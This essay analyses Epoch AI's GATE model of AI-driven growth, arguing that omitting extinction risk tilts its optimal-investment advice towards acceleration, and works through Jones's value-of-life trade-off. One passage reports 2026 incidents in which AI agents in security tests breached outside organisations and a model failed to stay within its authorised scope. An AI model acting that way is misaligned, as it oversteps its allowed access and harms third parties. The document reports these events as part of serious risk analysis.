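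Wages collapse in both scenarios with full automation. As long as some tasks need people, investment in machines can raise wages by making people's work more valuable. Once machines can do enough of the work, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker can earn no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. Wages can fall even before machines can do everything if automation outpaces the growth of the capital stock. In the fourth scenario, wages fall at first and recover once capital catches up.

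Korinek and Suh then calculate the speed of automation that would maximise wages. They find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, although society would give up a growing share of output. Their model includes no danger to human survival, but it still supports an argument for slower progress because they use it to maximise wages. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses the same four scenarios to argue that economic policy must be able to adapt, advice that favours neither faster nor slower progress. The paper bases this on how much outcomes differ with the pace of AI and the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

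*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, surveys published estimates of how much AI will add to GDP instead of building a model. The estimates range from about 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Goldman Sachs, for instance, expects 7 per cent over ten years. The highest estimate comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that the economy could grow by at least 45 per cent *a year* if machines could do every human task.

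The Council says that AGI would lead to explosive growth and a very different world, but places most of AGI's implications, "both economic and otherwise", outside the scope of its analysis, which deals mainly with specialised AI. By setting AGI aside, it excludes both the fastest growth and the kind of system that people who warn of extinction worry about most. Its table of estimates for how much AI might add to GDP does not show whether it would be better to reach those gains sooner.

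The report takes its policy direction from the administration's aim of American AI dominance. It opens with that aim and quotes President Trump's statement that the country will win the AI race. It then tracks investment, the performance of AI systems and their adoption, and credits deregulation with making data centres cheaper to build and so encouraging investment. The Council takes growth and national leadership as goals and presents the figures as progress towards them. It does not solve a planner's problem to show that more investment would be best.

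The Council notes that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, before any gains in productivity. Spending on data centres adds to GDP as soon as companies build them. In GATE, the same spending reduces current consumption and is worthwhile only if later consumption makes up for the loss. A reader who judges AI policy by GDP may therefore welcome an investment that GATE's planner would reject.

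Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter issue on the economics of AI, describes a 2026 growth paper in which Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter start from what technology companies are spending. They put the capital spending of the five largest data-centre operators at about $380 billion in 2025 and expect $1.09 trillion in 2027. If companies build data centres until another one would earn no profit, spending on this scale implies that they expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 per cent. US GDP in 2030 would then be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher, depending on whether further booms follow.

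The Wachters reverse the logic of GATE, which starts from assumptions about AI and calculates how much to invest. They start from actual spending, assume it is the right amount for the companies concerned, and work out what those companies must believe. Their method therefore cannot show that companies are investing too little from their own point of view. Windfall Trust points out that the implied boom is too large if companies are overbuilding or racing each other for market share. It also notes that the Wachters' paper covers the benefits of AI but not its dangers, and it considers the lowest of the three growth estimates the most useful for decisions.

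The other paper, by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, models data as a by-product of work. When people do a task, they generate data that helps AI learn that task and, to some extent, similar ones. When AI does the easy tasks, people move to the bottlenecks and their wages hold up for a while, but their work there produces data that eventually lets AI do those tasks too. According to Windfall Trust, the long-run result could be stagnant wages or even a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Even a projection of infinite growth is not advice to hurry. Windfall Trust concludes from the paper that people who specialise in bottleneck tasks may face the greatest risk of automation.

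### How the omission turns into advice

These cases suggest that leaving out catastrophe does not by itself produce advice to accelerate, because advice also requires a way of ranking the projected outcomes. Suppose there are two paths, neither with any risk of catastrophe. The fast path doubles output in ten years but reduces wages by 30 per cent, while the slow path raises both output and wages by half. Someone who ranks the paths by output will choose the fast one, but ranking them by wages would reverse the choice.

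The ranking in GATE comes from the planner's objective, while the ranking in the Council's report comes from a government that wants growth and technological leadership. Both can lead to advice to speed up, but they are open to different objections. A critic of GATE can change the utility function or add a hazard rate and run the model again. No equation in the Council's survey turns its growth estimates into a policy, so a critic has to argue about the Council's goals.

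Even a planner who cares only about consumption won't always recommend more investment. GATE's results support more investment because its optimum is far above what companies spend now. If companies spent $40 trillion in a year when the model's optimum was $25 trillion, the same planner would recommend spending less. The companies Golub describes, which are fighting for a monopoly, could overspend in this way even if AI posed no danger to human survival.

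The omission becomes important, however, once a planner or reader already favours growth. Such a person might still accept a slower path if it reduced a serious risk of extinction, but a model without that risk gives them no reason to. Adding catastrophe to a model that only makes projections would still not turn it into advice. Davidson's model with a hazard rate added would show how dangerous each path was, but somebody would still have to decide how much growth was worth giving up to avoid that danger.

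### GATE's uses and the founding of Mechanize

The clearest signs of GATE's influence are in research and commentary. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI says that the model already helps economists and researchers understand the main dynamics of AI development, but that realistic predictions would require calibrating it with real-world data and refining its equations and parameters. A week after GATE's release, Ege Erdil, who had started the project, discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025), which also covered jobs and the timing of advanced AI. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the interview doesn't show that its campaigns rely on GATE.

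The Council of Economic Advisers uses Epoch AI's data on training compute, the cost of AI systems and the revenue of AI companies, but its table of growth estimates does not include GATE. None of these examples is a policy decision or advocacy based on the $25 trillion figure.

Some of GATE's contributors later promoted faster automation. In April 2025, a month after the release, three of the model's six core contributors, Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, which creates simulated work environments and tests for training AI systems to do people's jobs. Besiroglu had coordinated the GATE project, and Barnett had worked on the text and the parameter settings. Potlogea and Ho, who wrote the June post about underinvestment, are also core contributors but were not among the founders.

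Mechanize's stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Its founders argued that full automation would bring explosive growth, great abundance and much higher standards of living. They also pointed to the size of the market, since workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Epoch AI had used similar arguments to explain why investors might spend trillions on AI, but Mechanize's founders used them as the case for starting a company, and so as a recommendation they intended to act on.

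Erdil has separately argued that developers can train AI systems to have the preferences they want, whereas an employer can only choose among workers who already have their own. He was discussing how AI might change companies, where managers struggle to make employees act in the firm's interest. If he is right, misalignment would be less likely and leaving it out of a growth model would matter less, though the risks of accidents and deliberate misuse would remain.

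The new company caused a dispute among people who worry about AI risk. Critics accused the founders of recklessly accelerating AI. The founders had worked at an organisation that many people supported because they hoped its research would make AI safer. The critics feared that people would now speak less openly to forecasters and that funders would hesitate to pay for such research. Some wanted a professional norm to restrict how researchers use what they learn at such organisations.

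An Epoch AI employee replied that relying only on forecasts from committed safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. Others asked what information the founders had misused, and pointed out that a rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer dislikes would apply equally to people who leave OpenAI over safety concerns. One of the critics objected to funding work that he thought would speed up AI, but agreed that people should still pay attention to the best forecasters, whatever those forecasters think about the risks.

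## The objection that the omission tilts advice towards acceleration

A critic can accept all of GATE's equations for chips, automation and output and still object to anyone using its optimum as advice. The objection rests on four claims:

1. The model ranks policies by an objective, which in GATE is the household's lifetime utility.
2. The harm that the model leaves out grows with investment in AI or with the speed of progress.
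3. That harm is large and likely enough to matter.
4. Readers act on the ranking.

If all four are true, advice based on the model will err towards investing more and moving faster. Some are much easier to defend than others, and most of GATE's critics have argued for only one or two.

### Why restraint always looks costly

GATE's planner judges every path by consumption alone, so anyone who simulates two policies can rank them by the lifetime utility each produces. *GATE* suggests simulating caps on training runs and taxes on hardware, but in the basic planner's problem these policies can never raise lifetime utility.

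Suppose X contains every path that the world's resources allow, and U(x) is the lifetime utility of path x. A cap removes some of these paths and leaves a smaller set, C. Then

max U(x) for x in C ≤ max U(x) for x in X

because every path in C was already available in X. A hardware tax has the same effect, even if the government hands all the revenue back, because it steers the planner towards a path that the planner could have chosen without the tax.

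This reasoning does not depend on GATE's parameters. A user could lower the discount rate to 3 per cent, strengthen the Baumol effect or raise the training requirement to 10^41 effective FLOP. Apart from errors in the computer's search, every run would still show that restraint either worsens the modelled outcome or makes no difference. Economists normally trust a result more if it holds under such changes, but this one holds because it is true of any maximisation problem, and it would hold just as well if AI were extremely dangerous.

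The parameters do affect the size of the loss. In the simplified calculation for GATE's household, having full automation a year sooner was worth about $42 trillion of consumption, so a cap that delayed it by a year would cost roughly that much. Somebody who considers AI dangerous might think an extra year of preparation is worth that loss. But a user who compares capped and uncapped simulations sees only the loss, because GATE doesn't model any catastrophe that the delay might prevent.

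The R&D wedge is a partial exception. When this setting is on, the planner undervalues research and spends too little on it, so a policy that changed the planner's choices could make the household better off. The most obvious such policy is a research subsidy, which would speed up AI.

In his review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub questioned the assumption behind the wedge. He wrote that research is not obviously underprovided in reality, because AI creates risks for society and firms do not bear the resulting harm. Slowing development might therefore be good for society. Golub called this a side point but thought the paper should mention it.

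He also recommended adding more taxes and subsidies to the model, which would be easy to do. A tax that represented AI's harms would make the planner invest less, and perhaps bring the simulated figures closer to actual spending. But the simulation would still count this restraint as a loss as long as the harms themselves did not reduce the household's utility.

Defenders of GATE can reply that its results are conditional on AI not causing a catastrophe. One commentator, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, set that belief aside when he assessed the model and found very high growth plausible under that condition. He was more worried that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which he thought would matter most if AI capabilities do not suddenly leap ahead.

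This reply works well for GATE's growth projections, which could be right about every world that avoids catastrophe, but less well for the optimum. A driver who assumed that no crash could happen would drive as fast as the car allowed. She might estimate her journey time accurately, but the assumption would still be a bad basis for choosing her speed.

### Whether faster progress means more danger

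The argument that investment increases danger starts from GATE's own assumption that more training compute produces systems that can do more tasks. A system that can do more can also cause more damage if it pursues the wrong aims or somebody misuses it. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research and regulation to catch up.

GATE's uncertainty setting shows what a modeller would have to change to include this link. With the setting on, the planner maximises

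Σ G(f_i) × U(x, f_i)

Here f_i is one possible course of automation, G(f_i) is the probability the planner assigns to it, and x is the planner's decisions. A modeller could add a course that ends in catastrophe. But G does not depend on x, so the planner's decisions can reveal which course is the true one but cannot make any course more likely. To represent the critics' concern, the model would have to make the probability of catastrophe rise with the size or speed of training runs.

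Training larger systems is also the planner's only way to find out how far automation can go. If catastrophe were possible, the planner might find out too late to adjust its plans.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised GATE for a different omission. In his review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he did not mention catastrophe but argued that GATE's assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman performance, in speed or quality. He asked, for example, whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories, or even bypass the existing supply chain with new technology. He ran the interactive version and found its most aggressive preset, the 95th-percentile scenario, much less aggressive than his own median expectation.

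Greenblatt's criticism implies that GATE underestimates how fast AI could advance. Correcting that alone would probably raise optimal investment. But many safety researchers worry most about systems that far surpass people. GATE leaves out both the potential benefit and the potential danger of such systems, so adding back only the benefit would worsen the tilt towards acceleration.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions about what happens close to full automation and afterwards. Once AI can do every task that people do, the planner stops training new systems, because abilities beyond human ones have no value in the model. Much of the planner's reward for investing early comes from high consumption after full automation. The $25 trillion figure therefore depends heavily on the period that GATE describes least well, which is also when the most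 capable systems would exist.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence about smaller failures. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August (*Path to Astra*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within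 its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

This evidence shows AI developers harming outsiders, as Golub's argument would predict, and shows that failures of control can delay the developers' own returns. It does not show how the chance of extinction changes with speed. By the simplified calculation, delaying full automation worldwide by even two weeks would cost more than $1 trillion of consumption. A partial pause at one company delays automation far less. Still, even a planner who cared only about consumption would have some reason to spend money on safety, an option that GATE does not include.

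The pauses also support the other side of the argument, because if failures delay developers and lose them money, developers have a reason to be careful even without model-based advice. This incentive helps prevent failures that a company can recover and learn from, but it protects much less against a first failure that nobody survives.

Economic growth might also reduce danger in the long run. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward* describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies at first accept a higher risk of extinction to grow faster. As they become richer, they spend more on reducing the risk, so it rises and then falls. Faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. For example, a risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 9.5 per cent over fifty years but only 4.9 per cent over twenty-five.

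The philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that humanity is living through a temporary period of high risk. But he objects that risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas in practice technological growth is a plausible source. If moving through the dangerous period twice as fast also doubled the risk in each year, the total risk in the example would again be 9.5 per cent, and any larger increase in yearly risk would make the faster path more dangerous.

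The claim that danger grows with investment is therefore plausible but uncertain. It is most convincing when spending on AI capabilities increases suddenly without a matching increase in safety research, the kind of increase GATE simulates.

### Whether the danger is large enough to matter

An omitted harm affects the ranking only if its probability multiplied by its size is large compared with the gains from moving faster. In GATE's utility function, a tenfold rise in the household's consumption adds 1.43 units of utility a year, while a fall to a tenth of today's level removes 4.04. Even a lasting collapse that people survive would therefore reduce the household's utility by almost three times as much as a tenfold gain would raise it.

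Estimating the probability is much harder. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an older study, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent by 2070. It called this figure subjective and highly unstable, and suggested that including a wider range of power-seeking scenarios might add a percentage point or two. One reader objected that 5 per cent implied 95 per cent confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed to him far too high.

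That disagreement is hard to settle with data. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophes, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Those guesses may be the best evidence available, but he recommends that policymakers also use methods that deal with uncertainty without requiring a probability. Some professional forecasters have a good record on short-term political and economic questions, but there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to events decades away.

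*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a stronger argument, that numerical estimates of this risk lack the justification that policymaking requires. Forecasters often start from how often similar events have happened, but nothing in history is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The industrial revolution and past accidents with mass deaths are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The essay accepts that history can offer qualitative insights.

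If this is right, it is a serious problem for critics who want to weigh a specific probability of catastrophe against GATE's gains. But it does not justify treating that probability as zero, which is in effect what a planner does when maximising utility in a model without catastrophe. Supporters of faster investment also could not argue that the risk is too small to worry about, since that claim depends on an unreliable estimate too.

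GATE includes other numbers that are little better than guesses. Epoch AI considered several rough arguments about how much more efficient algorithms could become. One, based on an image-recognition test, suggested a maximum gain of about ten billion times. Another, based on estimates of the computation needed to train human-level AI and the computation a brain performs in thirty years, suggested a trillionfold gain. A third was based on how long past progress might continue. Epoch AI chose a default maximum of 10,000 times and let users change it. It could have handled catastrophe the same way, with an optional setting and a wide range. Epoch AI could answer that its technical guesses at least start from measurements of chips, algorithms and brains, and that no comparable measurements exist for extinction.

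The critics' argument depends on how much the risk *changes* with investment or speed, so even a reliable estimate of the total risk would not be enough to support it. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 20 per cent however fast AI advances, and another puts it at 2 per cent on a fast path and 1 per cent on a slow one. Only the second has a safety reason to prefer the slow path, even though the first is far more pessimistic. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over the 45 years from 2025 to 2070, regardless of what the planner does, would add only about 0.11 percentage points to GATE's discount rate. If the same 5 per cent came entirely from a rush to build larger systems, avoiding that rush would remove all of it.

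Most published estimates give a total without showing how it would change if the world invested half as much. This is probably the weakest point in the objection, because critics can show that the effect of investment might be large but have no good measurement of it.

### Whether readers act on the ranking

A biased ranking does little harm if nobody uses it, and GATE's $25 trillion figure has no known role in any government's spending. If the model has influence, it is more likely to be through a general belief that the world invests too little in AI.

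Golub expected policy discussion to be one of the project's main effects, and argued for adding taxes and subsidies partly for that reason. The way Potlogea and Ho presented their results may also encourage people to use them in policy discussion. They put the case for much larger investments in the subtitle of their June 2025 post, but the reminder to weigh it against AI's harms appears only in brackets at the end of their discussion of investment, so some readers may remember the headline result without the reminder.

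Their main advice is more modest, however. They ask readers to change their beliefs about growth, and they warn against being confident that explosive growth is either impossible or almost certain. They consider both views equally hard to defend. A reader could follow all of this advice without supporting any increase in AI investment.

Readers may also correct for the omission themselves. One defender of Epoch AI's podcast pointed out that most of its listeners already know the arguments about AI risk, so repeating them would be preachy. Many readers of a technical paper about GATE might know those arguments too. Economists and officials, whom Epoch AI also hopes to reach, are less likely to know them.

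Scaling down an unrealistic figure like $25 trillion doesn't help much, because even a tenth of it would still mean a large increase in investment, to more than three times what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned for 2026. Scaling down suits omissions such as slow adoption or a shortage of electricity, which make the benefits of AI smaller or later. If more investment could make the world worse off, the reader has to ask whether investment should rise at all, as well as by how much.

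One commenter in an online discussion of GATE saw little point in a report that assumes away existential risk. He thought more ordinary problems did not deserve the attention, because extinction was so much worse than other outcomes and so little money went to preventing it. He did not mean this as a strong criticism of Epoch AI. His complaint differs from the one about biased advice because it would apply even if every reader understood what GATE leaves out. Research on a hypothetical future can still be useful to people who expect a different one.

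### Omissions that favour faster progress

GATE also leaves out benefits, some of which would strengthen the case for speed. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of GATE that including progress in technologies other than AI would make growth even faster. The GATE paper explains that the model omits this progress partly because, for many parameter values, it would make growth accelerate without limit. Consumption would then become infinite, and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve.

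This might seem to leave an enormous gain uncounted, but GATE's utility function limits how much it could matter. In the simplified calculation with 20 per cent growth after full automation, the household gained 28.6 units of discounted utility, counted from the moment of automation. If growth became infinitely fast at that moment, the household would reach maximum utility at once and gain

(1 / 0.45) × (1 / 0.05) ≈ 44.4

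units. Under these assumptions, even the most extreme technological progress after automation would be worth only about 55 per cent more than the growth already counted.

Longer lives are a more serious omission. GATE's household gains only from consumption, and the population grows at a fixed rate regardless of medical progress. A drug that saves a million people has no value in the model except through any effect on output. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI eventually made it possible to prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it one year sooner would save about six million lives. Somebody who places a high value on those lives could reasonably conclude that GATE understates the harm of delay.

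The objection therefore also requires that speed increase the harms missing from the model by more than it increases the missing benefits. The six million people in the medical example are about 0.07 per cent of the world's population. If everyone's life counts equally, an additional extinction risk of 0.07 percentage points would cancel the gain in expected lives, even without counting future generations. Existing estimates cannot establish whether a year's acceleration adds that much risk.

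## How a planner's choice changes when AI can cause extinction

Suppose people face a 10 per cent chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next twenty years, and the planner cannot change it. The hazard rate is then −ln(0.9) / 20, or about 0.53 per cent a year. A constant hazard rate adds to the discount rate, so a GATE user could include it by raising the discount rate from 5 per cent to 5.53 per cent. That change is small compared with the range of 3 to 7 per cent that Epoch AI considers reasonable. In the simplified calculation for GATE's household, the higher rate lowers the value of reaching full automation a year sooner from about $42 trillion of consumption to about $40 trillion.

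The planner's problem changes much more if the risk depends on what the planner does, because a slower path may then improve the household's chance of survival. To weigh that against the lost growth, the planner has to know how much being alive is worth.

### What GATE's utility function leaves open

GATE's utility formula, (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η), was designed to compare levels of consumption. When it is used to compare life with death, the result depends on the units in which consumption is measured. Suppose extinction has a utility of zero. If consumption is measured in multiples of today's average, today's utility is also zero, so the household is indifferent between living as it does now and dying out. World consumption averages roughly $10,000 per person. Entering this as 10, in thousands of dollars, makes a year of life worth about four years' consumption, while entering it as 10,000,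 in dollars, makes it worth about 138 years' consumption.

If extinction is impossible, all three versions lead to the same investments. A change of units only rescales utility and adds a constant, and neither affects which path is best. For example, adding k to every year's utility adds k / 0.0475, or about 21k, to the lifetime utility of every path.

If path x brings an immediate extinction risk of p(x), the planner instead compares paths by

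(1 − p(x)) × (U(x) + 21k)

The constant k now matters because the household receives it only if it survives. Suppose AI could permanently double consumption at a 10 per cent risk of extinction. With k at zero and today's consumption set to 1, expected utility per year rises from 0 to 0.54, so the planner accepts, and would accept even a 99 per cent risk. With k at 6, expected utility falls from 6 to 5.94, so the planner refuses.

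To include extinction caused by AI, *GATE* would need more than this constant. It tracks seven quantities from year to year: labour, ordinary capital, the chip stock, the size of the largest training run, chip efficiency, algorithmic efficiency, and total effective compute. It would need an eighth, the probability that people are still alive, and an equation that lowers this probability as the planner trains or runs more powerful systems.

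### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a figure of this size for the United States. A journal published the paper the following year (Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*).

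For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In terms of the utility function, this ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by it converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption. Jones chooses the constant in the utility function so that v is 6 at today's consumption. With η at GATE's default of 1.45, today's utility is then 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 8.22.

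### When Jones's planner stops using AI

Jones's planner decides only how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at the rate g and carries an extinction hazard of δ. To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. People who survive then consume the same amount every year, forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

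The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the utility of survivors whose consumption has grown from c₀. A little more time with AI raises utility by g × u′(c) × c if people survive, but puts the whole of u(c) at risk at the rate δ. The planner stops when the two are equal:

g × u′(c) × c = δ × u(c), or u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

In this example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year (g) and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year (δ). At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, and the planner goes ahead. As the household gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and a year of life becomes worth more. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio g / δ.

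How soon that happens depends on η. Jones gives results for η = 1 (log utility), 2 and 3. The row for 1.45, GATE's default, is calculated with his formula.

| η | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 8.8 | 2.4-fold | 8.4% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With η = 2, which means extra consumption loses value faster than under log utility, the same planner stops using AI after less than five years.

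The results are just as sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2 per cent a year, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts for any of the four values of η. The cut-off is about 1.7 per cent a year. Jones says that his hazard rates are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

GATE's much faster growth would only slightly raise the total risk that the planner with η at 1.45 accepts. If growth were 30 per cent instead of 10, with the hazard still at 1 per cent, this planner would use AI for about ten years and accept a total risk of 9.6 per cent. Faster growth makes it worth continuing until the household is much richer, but the household also reaches that point sooner. No combination of growth and hazard rates would lead this planner to choose a total risk above about 10.5 per cent. With log utility, the limit would be 63 per cent.

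The discount rate has no effect on these results. Survivors enjoy the extra consumption forever, and extinction takes away that same future, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. This depends on Jones's assumption that everything happens at once. In GATE, where the planner invests first and benefits later, the discount rate matters a lot.

### The break-even risk of a single gamble

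A planner might instead have to take or leave a single gamble. The break-even risk is then the probability of extinction at which the planner is indifferent:

break-even risk = 1 − (utility without the gamble / utility after winning it)

With η at 1.45 and today's consumption as the alternative, a permanent doubling of consumption justifies a risk of up to 9 per cent, and a tenfold rise justifies up to 19 per cent. Even unlimited consumption justifies no more than

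1 − 6 / 8.22 ≈ 27 per cent

because utility can never exceed 8.22. The limit is 14 per cent at η = 2. With log utility there is no limit, and unlimited consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics works with η above 1.

These figures are higher than the risks in the table because they are break-even points, where the planner gains nothing on balance. In a single gamble, the planner would accept a risk of up to 10.8 per cent in return for eight or nine years of AI use. A planner who can choose when to stop does so when the risk reaches 8.4 per cent, because the danger added by each further year then outweighs the benefit.

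Both calculations assume that consumption would stay constant without AI. Jones's second model instead lets it grow by 2 per cent a year. The model also discounts future utility by 2 per cent a year, half of which reflects people's ordinary chance of dying. At η = 1.45, even immediate and unlimited consumption would then justify an extinction risk of only about 19 per cent, because people would still become richer without AI.

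*'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises and extends Jones's paper, makes a similar change to his first model and lets the danger build up over time. In one of its examples, 2 per cent growth in the years without AI shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. In another, the planner no longer uses AI at all. The effect is smaller in most of the other examples.

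### When AI also saves lives

Jones then supposes that AI makes people richer and also halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction that the planner would accept for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2. The row for 1.45 again applies Jones's formula to GATE's default.

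| η | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 11% | 35% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In every row but the first, the longer lives matter more than the growth. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both change how likely people are to be alive.

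The last column stays above 25 per cent however high η is because longer lives alone justify a risk of that size. Halving the death rate lowers the rate at which Jones's planner discounts the future from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. That raises the value of a constant stream of utility from 50 to about 67 times its yearly value. A 25 per cent risk of extinction cuts the expected value by a quarter, back to about 50 times.

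This effect is smaller when the planner is less patient. GATE's planner discounts the future more heavily, so it gives little weight to most of the extra years, which come late. With GATE's discounting and η at 1.45, the acceptable risk rises from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent, rather than from 11 to 35 per cent.

A very patient planner may accept a high risk of extinction if AI also helps people live longer. For unlimited consumption at η = 2, Jones finds that putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 per cent to 3 per cent if AI doesn't affect mortality, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate the same while fewer people die. But he gets a similar result when the number of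 births each year is fixed. If each person then lives twice as long, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

These figures compare a world with AI to a world that never has it. For decisions about speed, the alternative to having AI now is usually having it later. A ten-year delay would mean the deaths of people whom AI could have saved in that time. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than losing two centuries of longer lives, as in Jones's comparison, so his 29 or 35 per cent can't be used as the acceptable risk of moving faster.

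### How far the value of life can be trusted

Small changes in the starting ratio of 6 can greatly change the planner's choice. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives consumption per person in 2023 as $56,000. Dividing the same $250,000 by that figure lowers the ratio to about 4.5. In the first model, the planner with η at 1.45 would then use AI for 13 years instead of nine and accept a 12 per cent risk.

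There are also reasons to use a higher ratio. The $10 million comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, and many people feel that the end of humanity would be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones accepts that this could justify more caution than his results suggest. If extinction counted twice as much as everyone's individual deaths, the ratio would be 12, and a planner facing 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard would never start.

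Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raises the same question about extinction and also points to a problem with η (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, 2023). In Jones's model, η determines how quickly the value of life rises with income. At GATE's η of 1.45, a household that is 10 per cent richer would value its life about 16 per cent more. The studies Lashkari cites find only 5 to 10 per cent more, which implies an η between about 0.3 and 0.8.

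With η that low, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, does not rise as people get richer, so the planner loses its reason to stop using AI. At η = 0.8, with 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent hazard, it would continue forever, even though extinction would eventually become almost certain. Few people would accept this advice, which suggests that a formula fitted to everyday safety decisions may be a poor guide to gambles with everyone's life.

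A higher η doesn't fit all the evidence either. At η = 1.45, the function implies that someone who consumes about $2,200 a year would be indifferent between living and dying, but hundreds of millions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living.

This matters for GATE because its household represents the whole world, and average consumption worldwide is about a quarter of Jones's figure for the United States. At that level, the same function implies that a year of life is worth 2.2 years of consumption instead of 6. The planner would then use AI for almost 23 years and accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If the value of life rises with income as slowly as Lashkari's studies suggest, a year of life would be worth at least 6 years of consumption to an average person worldwide, and the planner would be less willing to start using AI.

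Part of the difficulty is that η affects both how readily a planner shifts consumption between years and how much extinction risk it accepts for higher consumption. Epoch AI chose the value of η largely from studies of how readily households shift consumption from one year to another. But people could be quite willing to save for a richer future and still refuse to risk their lives for one. A version of GATE with extinction would need separate evidence for each kind of choice.

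### From years of AI use to trillions of dollars

Jones's planner chooses only when to stop using AI, not how much to spend on it. Growth (g) and danger (δ) per year of AI use are fixed. To work out how much to invest, a modeller would have to know how additional spending changes both.

Suppose more investment doubled growth under AI from 10 to 20 per cent a year. If the hazard rate also doubled, from 1 to 2 per cent, the ratio of growth to hazard, g / δ, would stay at 10. The planner would stop at the same level of consumption in half as many years, with the same total risk, and would be indifferent between the two paths. If the hazard rate rose only to 1.5 per cent, the planner would prefer the faster path, and if it rose to 3 per cent, the slower one. Jones's rule is therefore compatible with advice to speed up if the hazard rate rises proportionally less than growth.

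The value of life can also be added to the simplified calculation for GATE's household, in which full automation comes in ten years and consumption then grows by 20 per cent a year. Having automation a year sooner was worth 0.89 units of discounted utility. With a year of life worth six years' consumption, the household's whole future is worth about 138 units: 120 for being alive at today's standard of living and 18 for the growth that automation brings. An immediate extra extinction risk of

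0.89 / 138 ≈ 0.64 per cent

would cancel the gain. If the danger came only when automation did, the figure would be about 0.9 per cent, because the household would already have enjoyed nine years. With the lower ratio of 2.2, an immediate extra risk of about 1.4 per cent would cancel it.

So if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, even a 1 per cent extra risk of immediate extinction would outweigh the benefit of an acceleration for which GATE's household would give up $42 trillion of consumption. This doesn't show whether investing $25 trillion is too much. That depends on how many years sooner the investment would bring automation, which GATE could estimate, and on how much extinction risk it would add, which neither GATE nor Jones's model can estimate.

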